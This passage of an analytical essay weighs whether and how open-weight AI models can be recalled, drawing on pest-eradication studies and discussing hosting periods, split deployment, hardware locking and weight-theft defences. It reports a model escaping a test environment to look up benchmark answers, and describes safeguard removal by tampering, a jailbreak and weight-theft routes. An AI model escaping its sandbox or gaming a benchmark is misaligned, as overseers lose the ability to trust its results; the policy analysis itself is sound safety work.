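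Both claims are plausible, but for different models. Few people could run Kimi K3 well without a cloud company, so a ban that covered the big cloud companies would shut out most of its American users. A ban would do much less to limit the use of a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

#### China

The Chinese government has the most direct power over Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which publish many of the best open-weight models. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) finds that the rules mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. Regulators can order a provider to suspend a service. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to an American company that runs Chinese weights for American customers.

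The Chinese government could probably persuade Moonshot to delete its official uploads without citing any rule, but it couldn't order Hugging Face to delete copies uploaded by other people. The US government has power over Hugging Face but not over Moonshot. A recall order would therefore work much better if both governments backed it. MacCarthy thinks they might, because they already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres and, as of August, were due to start talks on AI safety in September. But police in both countries agree that those activities are crimes, whereas the two governments could disagree about recalling a model, since one that alarms the US government may be one of China's most successful exports.

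### Whom an order could bind

| Recipient | What it could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Switch off a hosted model, or delete its own uploads of an open-weight one | Everything people have downloaded |
| Download site | Delete the files and known derivatives | Downloaded copies and foreign sites |
| Cloud company | Stop running the model for customers | Private machines and foreign clouds |
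| Business | Delete its copies and change models | Copies at firms that ignore the order |
| Private owner | Delete the file | Copies whose owners nobody can identify |

Article 93 covers only part of the first row. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Most people who make derivatives would therefore never receive a request, even if the original's developer did.

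Download sites are the most useful target after the developer, because there are few big ones and each holds many derivatives. The AI Act leaves their liability to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Sites can lose their protection from liability under that law if they knowingly leave illegal material up, but no court has decided whether a recalled model would count as illegal.

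Hugging Face may also be changing owners, since Stokel-Walker reports its sale to Nvidia. Nvidia needs American export licences, so it would struggle to defy the US government. But it earns money when people run open-weight models on its chips, and it has already campaigned against restrictions, so it might challenge a recall order in court first. Even if Nvidia obeyed at once, ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China, wouldn't have to.

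A cloud company can easily stop offering a model by name, though customers may still load the file privately on rented servers. Businesses that use a model themselves are easier to hold to a recall than you might expect given how many there are. They have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them, and most have no reason to risk a penalty when they can use another model.

A recall would also have to reach private owners. MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, which many governments have enforced even though some criminals keep their guns. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned many rifles and shotguns and bought back about 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of those in private hands. But unlike someone who hands in a rifle, someone who deletes a model in front of an inspector may have another copy at home. A ban on possession could still reduce the number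 of people who openly use or share a model, though that would be control rather than recall.

### Users who depend on a hosted model

Even a developer that keeps every copy of a model on its own servers can find it hard to remove if users object. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and the following week he said that OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it ever retired the model.

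OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, when it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. With hundreds of millions of users, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and some protested again. This time OpenAI went ahead. It had already had six months to move most people to newer models, which seems to have mattered more than the notice.

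In both cases the company made a commercial decision that it was free to reverse. A government order to remove a dangerous model would have left it less choice, but users could then have pressured the government instead. Dependence can also be strongest where a model does the most harm. Users loved GPT-4o for its warmth, and by the time it was retired several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with it had contributed to a relative's suicide. If an official waited for users to lose interest in such a model, the most vulnerable users would be exposed to it for longest.

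The protesters could only complain, because none of them had the model's weights. If OpenAI had published the weights, the protesters could have continued using GPT-4o, and the most devoted would have kept copies for everybody else.

### Whether to block publication in advance

If orders can't reach most copies of an open-weight model, the decision to publish it should need more evidence than a decision to offer the same model on a server. A simple comparison shows how much more. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, p the chance that it proves dangerous, H the harm a dangerous model would do if nobody ever removed it, and s the share of that harm that happens before a recall. A release is worthwhile if

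B > p × s × H.

Suppose H is 1,000 times B. For an open-weight model, s is close to 1, so publishing is worthwhile only if p is below 0.1%. If the operator of a hosted model could switch it off after 5% of the harm had occurred, the limit on p would be 2%.

Özcan and colleagues argue for a stricter test on similar grounds. They want developers to publish the weights of an advanced model only if they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't reassure them, because people may discover only after a model's release that it was too dangerous. They also point out that one company can publish a model that another would have judged unsafe to publish.

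One objection to testing open-weight models is that users can strip out the safeguards afterwards. Testers can meet this objection by testing the model with its safeguards already removed, since that is the version an attacker would use. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also get round the safeguards of hosted models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is a weaker answer, because the operator of a hosted model can stop customers fine-tuning it and cut off anyone who seems to be distilling it.

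*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, argues that a government should need extraordinary evidence to block a model's release. It accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting publication. But it would require clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than just move it to another country or website. As of July 2026, the author had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would.

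The first condition reduces H in the formula, because only the additional harm counts. If attackers could already get 90% of the help elsewhere, the limit on p for an open-weight model would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The second condition is hard to meet while governments act separately. If the US government blocked an American release and Moonshot published an equivalent model a month later, American developers would have lost customers for only a month's delay.

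Supporters of open weights also think B is larger than their opponents do. Researchers can examine a model's internals, small companies can compete without paying a rival for access, and a security team can run the model on a network that data isn't allowed to leave. Özcan and colleagues agree that such benefits are likely but find few studies that measure them. They rely on indirect signs, such as the nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024.

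Users outside the United States benefit when a model is hard to recall. The American order against Fable 5 cut off foreign customers too, but a similar order could not switch off an open-weight model running on a European hospital's own machines. A rule that kept every model recallable would leave those users dependent on whoever could order a recall.

The two sides are closer on testing than on bans. The Drupal founder would make developers responsible for testing their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in July that he wanted to ban open weights, but supported compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It is harder to decide what should happen when the results are unclear. MacCarthy describes one such result, in which Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and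 got an answer. The method it described may not work, and much of the answer may already have been in textbooks. The stricter rule would make a developer with a result like that wait for experts to check it, while the looser one would let the developer publish without waiting.

The looser rule is reasonable where takedowns and prosecutions can reduce the harm later, as with fraud. It is much harder to defend for biological weapons, where the first clear evidence might be an outbreak.

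## How the chance of success falls with time and spread

Evidence that a species or an AI model is dangerous usually arrives after it has begun to spread. Officials then have to judge whether they can still remove all of it. Ecologists mostly advise them to act fast, while the infestation is small. This advice implies that delay and spread each make eradication less likely to succeed, and a team led by the biologist Therese Pluess tested both claims in two studies published in 2012.

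### What predicted success in 136 campaigns

In *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) analysed 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases in 26 countries. None of the targets was a mammal or a bird, so these campaigns don't overlap with the island campaigns that Spatz and colleagues counted. Pluess and colleagues counted a campaign as a success only if the authorities had officially declared the pest eradicated, which happened in 49% of cases.

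The researchers tested four possible explanations for success: how soon the campaign began, how far the pest had spread, how much the authorities knew and had planned in advance, and whether the campaign took place on an island. They measured spread on a four-step scale. A local infestation was a single outbreak, such as one greenhouse or field. A regional one had up to ten outbreaks, a national one usually had more, and an international one involved several countries.

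They fitted a statistical model for each of the 16 combinations of these factors and scored each model on how well it matched the data, with a penalty for every extra factor. The best-scoring model included only extent. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in extent cut the odds of success by about 43% (95% confidence interval 13% to 62%). Delay, preparation and islands made no clear difference. A wide spread didn't rule out success, since 32% of the national campaigns succeeded.

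This is only weak evidence that speed is unimportant, because authorities began 74% of the campaigns within a year, which left few slow ones for comparison. Delay was also measured crudely. The researchers meant to count from the pest's arrival, but when that date was unknown they counted from the first record. A campaign against an insect that had bred unnoticed for ten years could therefore count as an immediate response.

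### A larger dataset and a different answer on speed

In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012) expanded the dataset to 173 campaigns against 94 species and examined 29 factors using classification trees. Software builds each tree by finding the yes-or-no question that best separates successes from failures, splitting the campaigns by their answers, and repeating the search within each group.

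When the researchers made the software begin with factors that managers can influence, it first split the campaigns at an infested area of 4,905 hectares (a square about seven kilometres across). It then split the larger infestations by how soon the campaign began.

| Infested area | Start of campaign | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4,905 hectares | Any time | 66.7% |
| Above 4,905 hectares | Any time | 32.5% |
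| Above 4,905 hectares | Within 11 months | 46.6% |
| Above 4,905 hectares | Later | 15.2% |

A fast response tripled the success rate for large infestations, but the rate was still lower than for small ones. Among small infestations, the next best predictor of success was whether the authorities had banned the movement of material that might carry the pest.

In another analysis from the same study, which combined several hundred small decision trees, campaigns that began within about four years of the pest's arrival or detection were likely to succeed, and later ones were likely to fail. Once a pest had been present for 50 years, further delay made no difference to the chance of success.

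The larger dataset is an extension of the smaller one, so the two studies probably disagree about speed because of their methods. The 16 models assumed that every extra month of delay had the same effect, whatever the size of the infestation, and some pests had been present for more than 1,000 months. An effect confined to the first few years or to large infestations would therefore have been hard to detect, but a decision tree can detect both.

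Neither study found that eradication was more likely to succeed on islands, and in the larger one it was less likely. The researchers classed New Zealand as an island, and an insect that has spread across it occupies far more land than the rats on a typical islet. This may explain why the results seem to contradict the record of rat and goat eradications. The sea may help mainly by limiting how far a pest can spread, which these studies had already measured as extent.

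#### How far to trust the thresholds

The 4,905-hectare threshold is approximate. The researchers didn't know the infested area for 73 of the 173 campaigns, so the software used other factors to estimate whether each was above or below the threshold. The tree correctly classified 67% of the successes and 65% of the failures among campaigns held back for testing, compared with about half for guessing. Campbell Island is more than twice the threshold size, yet a single winter's baiting cleared it of rats.

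Both studies counted campaigns that were still running in December 2009 as failures. Large infestations take longer to clear, so this rule probably exaggerates the effect of size. For example, the smaller study lists three failures against the pink bollworm, and at least some of these were probably part of the American programme that later succeeded. Relying on official declarations can also lead to failures being counted as successes. The same study lists three successes in three campaigns against the medfly, but some entomologists think the fly has survived California's declared eradications.

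The most serious gap is in the data on money and commitment. Pluess and colleagues found costs for only 35% of the first 136 campaigns and staff numbers for only 15%. For the larger study, they asked managers how well the parties had worked together. Managers described the coordination as "well functioning" in 120 of 148 replies and said there had been none in only one, so the answers couldn't explain why half the campaigns failed. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether campaigns against large infestations fail because the infestations are large or because agencies spend too little on them.

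### Weeds in California

The California Department of Food and Agriculture recorded the effort it put into trying to eradicate 53 infestations of 18 kinds of weed between 1972 and 2000. It considered an infestation eradicated after three consecutive years without a plant of that weed. Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed the records in a chapter of *Turning the Tide* (2002), edited by Veitch and Clout.

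| Infested area (hectares) | Eradicated | Unfinished | Share eradicated | Average hours, eradicated | Average hours, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 87% | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 | 3 | 4 | 43% | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 | 5 | 9 | 36% | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 | 3 | 10 | 23% | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 0% | – | 42,751 |

An hour's work cost about $96, including transport, herbicide and equipment. Successful eradications in the smallest group therefore cost about $6,000 on average, while the four largest infestations had cost an average of $4.1 million each and still had weeds. Rejmánek and Pitcairn list these four as ongoing, not failed, but think it very unlikely that anyone could eradicate an infestation of more than 1,000 hectares with realistic resources.

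Judging by their figures, the limit is partly financial. The department spent about 800 hours per hectare on infestations of 0.1 to 1 hectare, but 16 hours per hectare on those above 1,000 hectares. The infestations of 1.1 to 100 hectares that it eradicated took an average of 103 hours per hectare. At that rate, clearing 1,000 hectares would cost about $10 million, more than twice what it had spent on average on its largest infestations.

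Area can also be misleading. The department eradicated three infestations of over 100 hectares, but in each it had to treat less than one hectare. Staff had to search a lot of land but found few plants to kill.

Australia had a similar result with kochia, a weed that farmers had sown as fodder on salty land. Officials cleared it from 98% of the properties where it was known to grow. The infestation covered 3,277 hectares, but the work took less than five hours per hectare, presumably in part because officials could start from the farms that had planted it. So the number of places to treat, and whether their locations are known, may matter more than the total area.

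### A mussel in Darwin

Darwin, on Australia's north coast, has eight-metre tides, so double lock gates separate its marinas from the sea. On 27 March 1999, divers from the national science agency found black-striped mussels, relatives of the zebra mussel, in one of the marinas. The same divers had seen none there six months earlier. There were now up to 23,650 per square metre, as Bax and colleagues report in another chapter of Veitch and Clout's volume.

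Three days after the discovery, the Northern Territory's cabinet changed the law so that officials could quarantine the marinas. Nobody was sure what would kill the mussels, so scientists tried several poisons on them in beakers. Chlorine took about four days to kill them all even at a high dose, whereas copper sulphate took 38 hours. Workers had begun treating the marinas within nine days of the discovery. They eventually used 187 tonnes of liquid bleach and 7.5 tonnes of copper sulphate, accepting that this would kill the other animals there too.

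On 12 April divers found no live mussels at their monitoring sites, but four days later some turned up on a boat that had just left the marina. A closer search found two more live ones among several hundred thousand dead, and workers added more poison around them.

Boats were the greater danger because a young mussel can breed about a month after it settles, so a boat carrying mussels might start a new population within weeks. Officials identified 420 boats at risk, 197 of which had already put to sea. Shortly before the quarantine, 57 fishing boats had left to join a fleet of 137 prawn trawlers. The fisheries authority contacted the fleet and kept it at sea until divers had inspected the 57 boats, none of which carried mussels. The campaign involved more than 280 people and cost over 2.2 million Australian dollars, not counting their pay. After a year without a find, the authorities considered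 the mussel eradicated.

The government couldn't have waited much longer, but speed alone would not have been enough. The lock gates confined most of the mussels, and the marina operators had recorded every boat that passed through. Bax and colleagues think nobody could have traced the exposed boats without the gates and records.

### A seaweed in Monaco and California

The authorities had more time to act against *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical seaweed popular in aquariums. It escaped from the Oceanographic Museum of Monaco in about 1984. According to California Water Boards' *Killer Algae*, it grew from a patch of one square metre to more than a hectare by 1989. Its area therefore grew about 6.3-fold a year, so by the removal condition, divers would have had to remove more than 84% of it each year to shrink it.

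Nobody ran an eradication campaign in those years. By 1991, when people called for one, the seaweed covered about 30 hectares, and the authorities still didn't attempt it. By the end of 2000, the seaweed had colonised about 131 square kilometres of seabed in six countries.

In June 2000 the same strain was found in a lagoon at Carlsbad, California. Woodfield and Merkel (2006), in *Eradication and Surveillance of Caulerpa taxifolia within Agua Hedionda Lagoon, Carlsbad, California*, say it had probably been there for at least four years, but it covered only 1,047 square metres, about the area of four tennis courts. Treatment began 17 days after the discovery. Divers covered each patch with a plastic sheet and put chlorine underneath.

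Divers last found the seaweed in September 2002 and kept searching for three more years. To learn how much the divers were missing, the organisers placed artificial seaweed in the lagoon. In 2005 the divers found between 48% and 66% of the small pieces. From repeated trials like this, Woodfield and Merkel estimated the probability that the seaweed was gone at 97.7% in the worst conditions and 99.9% in average ones.

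In July 2006 officials announced in a news release, *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006), that the seaweed was gone from Carlsbad and from a smaller site near Los Angeles. The Southern California Caulerpa Action Team (SCCAT), a group of agencies and local organisations, ran the eradication. The work took eight years and cost more than $7 million, according to SCCAT's *Newport Caulerpa Rapid Response Eradication Plan* (2021).

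The age of the infestation doesn't explain why California succeeded. At its early rate of growth, the seaweed off Monaco would have covered about 1,600 square metres in 1988, after four years. A campaign then would have had to treat an area not much larger than the one in Carlsbad, though in open water. By 1991 the area was almost 290 times as large as Carlsbad's. The Californians could also learn from the Mediterranean. The United States had banned imports of the strain in 1999, so the agencies already knew what it could do and quickly agreed to eradicate it.

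The mussel, by contrast, took only six months to fill a marina and threaten a coastline. A deadline in months or years for one species is therefore a poor guide to the deadline for another that spreads at a different speed.

### How fast published models spread

Unlike an infestation that starts in one square metre, a published model can be in many places on its first day. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it had already arranged for more than a dozen companies and software projects to support them, including the cloud businesses of Microsoft and Amazon. People could run the models on several companies' servers that day.

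Most public figures on what happens next are counts that companies chose to announce.

| Model | Published | Period | Downloads | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | One week | Over 1.2 million | Over 600 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | One week | About 3 million, including derivatives | Over 500 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | About two weeks | Over 5 million | Over 400 |

The figures for Llama 3 come from Meta, and the others come from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, and his staff. All the figures include repeat downloads, and companies tend to announce them only for their most popular models. The counts for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are the most useful because they separate the original from its derivatives. In the first week, people downloaded the derivatives 2.5 million times, five times as often as the original. A recall order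 that covered only the original would already have missed most of the downloads.

The best evidence on the first hours is still Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2, which came about a day after release and was too late. Copying a model takes much less time than that. The larger gpt-oss model is about 65 gigabytes and downloads in nine minutes over a gigabit connection. Models can also be altered quickly. Eight days after OpenAI published gpt-oss, the researcher Jack Morris released a version of the smaller model that had lost much of its safety training.

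Stan (2026), in *American models broke into Hugging Face*, reports Delangue's statement that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the site over the previous year, more than any other country's. This matters for extent because Pluess and colleagues' scale depends partly on how many governments have to act, and a popular model can reach the top of that scale within minutes.

Download counts also don't show where a model goes next. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models in July, commercial American models refused to process its logs because they contained attack code. The company instead ran a copy of Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

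### From hectares to copies

These figures don't show how the chance of recalling a model falls with time and spread, because hectares and months of infestation can't be converted into numbers of copies and hours online. Pluess and colleagues could estimate thresholds because they had 88 successes and 85 failures to compare, but no dataset of model recall attempts exists.

The earlier arithmetic for 10,000 holders of a model can still show why extent matters so much, if we apply it to smaller numbers too. If each holder independently has a chance u of being out of reach, the chance that a recall reaches all n of them is

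(1 − u)ⁿ.

Suppose also that people download the original 500,000 times in the first week, as they did with R1, and that one download in 100 creates a new holder who keeps the file. The model then gains about 30 holders an hour.

| Holders | Time since publication | Chance of reaching all if 1 in 1,000 is out of reach | If 1 in 100 is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 99% | 90% |
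| 100 | 3.4 hours | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 34 hours | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 14 days | 1 in 22,000 | Practically zero |

Both shares are guesses. If only one download in 1,000 created a lasting holder, all the times in the table would be ten times longer, and the chance of success in the more favourable column would take two weeks to fall to 37%. The calculation also leaves out holders who pass the model on. A single re-upload on a site that ignores the order could put thousands of copies out of reach.

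Delay makes a recall harder only if more people obtain copies of the model in the meantime. GPT-4o, a hosted model, had been in use for 21 months when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. That time had not made it harder to switch off, although users had become attached to it. Among the eradication campaigns Pluess and colleagues studied, the closest match to a hosted model is a campaign against a greenhouse pest, because the walls contain the pest and the grower usually wants it gone. The greenhouse campaigns succeeded 91.7% of the time.

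A developer who publishes an open-weight model by mistake might also be able to recall it months later if hardly anyone wants it. In 2024 Cailean Osborne and colleagues found that more than 70% of the models on Hugging Face had no downloads, while 1% of models accounted for 99% of downloads. But a dangerous model is unlikely to stay obscure if people want it for the same ability that makes it dangerous.

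Acting within a day rather than a month would make a model easier to control after it has spread widely, but it wouldn't complete a recall. A fast response tripled the success rate even for large infestations, but officials can often map those. Pluess and colleagues stress that they have to, because any outbreak outside the known boundary will keep growing. No one can draw such a boundary around a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

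## Early measures that keep recall possible

A complete recall may be possible for only hours or days after a model is released for download, so a developer who wants to keep that option has to act before publication. Some early measures keep a complete recall possible by ensuring that every copy of the weights is known and within reach. Others only make the model less harmful if a recall fails. For example, a model trained without texts on dangerous pathogens is as hard to recall as any other, but the copies that nobody can find may do less damage.

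### Movement bans, host tests and sterile fish

Authorities fighting a plant pest often forbid people to move soil, plants or equipment that might carry it. The ban keeps the pest inside an area that the authorities have already mapped, so the number of places to treat stops growing. Pluess and colleagues recorded such bans in 54 of the 173 campaigns they studied, and they could compare campaigns with and without a ban for infestations below their threshold of 4,905 hectares.

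| Small infestations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Movement ban | Close to 90% |
| No ban, farms, greenhouses and other man-made habitats | Over 80% |
| No ban, natural habitats, plants that escaped from cultivation | Over 80% |
| No ban, natural habitats, other pests, the Americas | 59.3% |
| No ban, natural habitats, other pests, Europe and Australasia | 11.5% |

A ban seems to matter most where nothing else contains the pest. In a greenhouse, the walls and a worried owner already provide much of the containment that a ban would. But authorities that impose bans may also be quicker or better funded, so some of the difference in outcomes probably has other causes.

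The equivalent for a model is a rule that it may be stored only on a list of named machines. The rule is easy to enforce while the list is short, but it fails as soon as somebody copies the model to a machine that isn't on the list.

Before releasing an insect to control a weed, researchers do host-range testing to find out which other plants it might attack. This makes it less likely that anyone will want to recall the insect, but it doesn't make recall easier. Researchers cage the insect with one plant species and watch whether it feeds, lays eggs and produces young that survive. They begin with the weed's closest relatives and move on to more distant ones and to crops, usually testing dozens of species. If the insect attacks one of them, they often repeat the test with the weed also in the cage, because a starving insect will eat plants it would ignore outdoors. Testing commonly takes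 five to ten years, and estimates of its cost range from several hundred thousand dollars to over two million for each insect species.

That spending seems to make releases safer, since attacks on other plants became rarer as testing improved. Testers can still miss things, as they did with the tamarisk beetle, which went through caged trials and then adapted to shorter days. A general-purpose model is much harder to test this way because people will ask it to do more things than anyone can list, while botanists can list the plants growing near a release site.

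Sterile animals come closest to a release that people can take back. American lake managers stock sterile grass carp, large Asian fish that eat water weeds. Fish farmers put newly fertilised eggs under high pressure for a few minutes, which makes each egg keep an extra set of chromosomes. The fish that hatch eat weeds as usual but can't produce viable young. Farmers test every fish before sale, and a government inspector then has them retest 120 from each batch and rejects the batch if even one is fertile. The first test matters more, because if one fish in 100 were fertile, a sample of 120 would include no fertile fish 30% of the time.

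Under the removal condition, a sterile population will shrink without hunters. If four fifths of the fish survive each year and none breed, L is 0.8. However, grass carp can live for over 20 years, so the population may take a long time to disappear. The method also can't help where fertile fish already live, as they do in the Mississippi basin and in rivers that flow into Lake Erie.

A copy of a model's weights works exactly like the original, and anyone can copy it again. A developer who wants the equivalent of a sterile fish, which cannot breed, therefore has to hold back something the model needs to run. That could be a key, a piece of the model or, most simply, all of the weights.

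### What two weeks of hosting can reveal

A developer that plans to publish weights can first offer the model on its own servers. Until publication, the developer holds every copy and can switch the model off in a day. It can also monitor how people use the model, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access in steps so that the developer can find unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

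OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse during that time. But in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica of the largest version, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI still controlled its own largest version, but it could no longer keep an equivalent from the public.

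Moonshot has since hosted models for much shorter periods before releasing their weights. It offered Kimi K3 on its own servers from 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. The British and American government institutes that test AI models published a joint assessment on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks that involved attacking flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, which the best closed models did on about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

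The results were reassuring, and they arrived four days before the weights were due to be released. But the institutes had tested only hacking, and they ran a limited selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall estimate of K3's ability rested on the 41 browser tasks alone. They also found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot had announced the release date before anyone outside the company had finished testing, so bad results would have changed the outcome only if Moonshot had chosen to wait.

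At least one problem also came to light only after the 11 days. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then the weights had been public for days or weeks.

K3.1 Pro was hosted for 12 days, from 23 October to 4 November. During that time, Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders couldn't yet check the company's figures. The most important safety figure compared the model with an internal version trained without the same precautions, and outsiders couldn't use that version.

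How long a period of hosting should last depends on how quickly problems come to light. It took about three days with the GPT-4o update, two with the jailbreak of Fable 5, and at least 16 with K3's escape. If a problem has the same chance of surfacing every day and takes T days on average, the chance that it surfaces within w days of hosting is

1 − e^(−w/T).

| Average time for the problem to surface | 11 days of hosting | 90 days | One year |
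|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 30 days | 31% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 180 days | 6% | 39% | 87% |

T gets longer when fewer people use the model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. As a result, few new users could join and notice anything wrong for most of the 11 days.

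Malicious users may also wait for the public release, since they have little reason to misuse a model on the developer's servers, where staff can watch, when the weights will be public in a week or two. The developer can partly make up for this by letting customers fine-tune the model on its servers during the hosting period. Casper and colleagues expect a developer in that position to accept almost any training data, to see realistic misuse.

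A longer wait hurts some developers more than others. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a company with few chips use the computing power that others have built. If Moonshot had hosted K3 alone for 90 days, it would probably have turned customers away for most of that time. A rule that imposed the same wait on everyone would therefore hurt Moonshot more than an American company with more chips.

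### Limited downloads and locked weights

A developer can also give the weights only to identified recipients who sign a contract and keep their copies on agreed machines. It can then recall the model by contacting each recipient. The record so far is poor, since Meta's first LLaMA and an unpublished Mistral model both leaked after the companies shared them with a limited group.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients and the time they hold the file. If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that none of them does is 61% after one year and 22% after three. The developer can hide a different watermark in each recipient's copy, which would show where a leaked file came from. That might make staff more careful, but it wouldn't help the developer recover a file that had already leaked.

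Many download pages that claim to restrict access only ask visitors to accept conditions, so the developer doesn't learn who they are. A licence has the same limitation. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Moonshot published K3 under restrictive terms. These give it grounds to sue a company that breaks them, but no list of who has the file. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

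Split deployment is the closest equivalent to releasing sterile fish. Users download part of the model and the developer keeps the rest. For each word fragment, the user's computer does part of the calculation and sends the result to the developer's server, which finishes the calculation. If the developer switches off the server, every downloaded part stops working, including those on machines that nobody could find.

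Casper and colleagues describe two weaknesses. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small, and nobody knows how much of a very large model a developer would have to hold back to prevent this. The constant traffic between the two machines also slows the model down. In another version, people would download the whole model encrypted and run it without decrypting it, and the developer would encrypt each question. But existing software only handles models with tens of millions of parameters, and K3 has at least 28,000 times as many.

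Hardware locking relies on the chip instead. The developer distributes the weights in encrypted form, and only approved chips hold the key. If each key expired after 30 days and the developer stopped renewing them, every locked copy would stop working within a month, wherever it was. That is slower than switching off a server, but it would be unusually fast for copies on other people's machines.

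However, if one person extracts the decrypted weights from an approved chip, they have an ordinary file that anyone can copy. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company used a device costing less than $1,000 to read secrets from the protected memory of Intel and AMD server chips. The keys they obtained also let them bypass Nvidia's protection for its AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which anyone running a downloaded model on their own machine has. Casper and colleagues think the need for special secure hardware would rule out many smaller developers, and they expect hardware locking to be useful only in niche applications, if at all.

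### Preventing theft and practising the shutdown

All these measures fail if someone steals an unprotected copy. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing staff and breaking into a data centre. They advised developers to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. They also thought no company could yet reliably keep out the most capable governments.

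One defence against theft is to limit how much data can leave the operator's servers. This need not slow down the service, because a hosted model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun using limits of this kind. A service that sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends about 350 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use 1% of that traffic undetected would need about 290 days to remove a 1,000-gigabyte model, compared with 13 minutes over an unrestricted ten-gigabit connection.

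The thief could compress the weights to an eighth of their size and finish the transfer in about five weeks, with some loss of quality. Someone who carries the weights out on a disk or steals them from a less careful partner avoids the traffic limit. Traffic limits are therefore most useful for giving the operator's staff time to notice a remote theft.

The operator of a hosted model should also practise switching it off. A drill would show how long the last machine takes to stop and whether partners respond, and it might reveal a forgotten, unlisted test server. Netflix has done something similar for over a decade with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours so that engineers have to build services that survive it.

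The drill should include a substitute model, because users who lose a service and get no replacement will resist the next recall. An operator could move 1% of its customers to the substitute for an hour and see what breaks. The substitute must not share the fault that would prompt a recall, which probably rules out a closely related model. It may also perform worse than the original, so a customer such as a hospital needs to know in advance which tasks the substitute can't do.

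Evidence from eradication campaigns weakly supports preparation. In their larger study, Pluess and colleagues found that campaigns were less likely to succeed when the authorities had little or no information or planning in place before the pest arrived, but they found no clear effect in their smaller study. A drill also can't reproduce the hardest case, in which a partner's government wants the model to stay available.

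Reliable substitutes might also reduce demand for published weights. Solaiman and colleagues list stability as a benefit of running a model locally, because nobody can change or remove it without the user's consent, whereas a hosted model can change without notice. Hosting companies would meet part of that need by firmly promising notice and providing a tested replacement, although they would have to break that promise in an emergency recall.

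### Training a model to know less

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks filtering training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. Filtering can make harm from copies of a model less likely or less severe, but it doesn't make the copies easier to find.

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in a later stage of training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well these refusals survive deliberate changes to the model. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. Every model could be made to comply with harmful requests by at least one kind of tampering while keeping at least 90% of its score on a general test. Most of the models were small, but the result suggests that teaching a model to refuse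 hides a dangerous ability without removing it.

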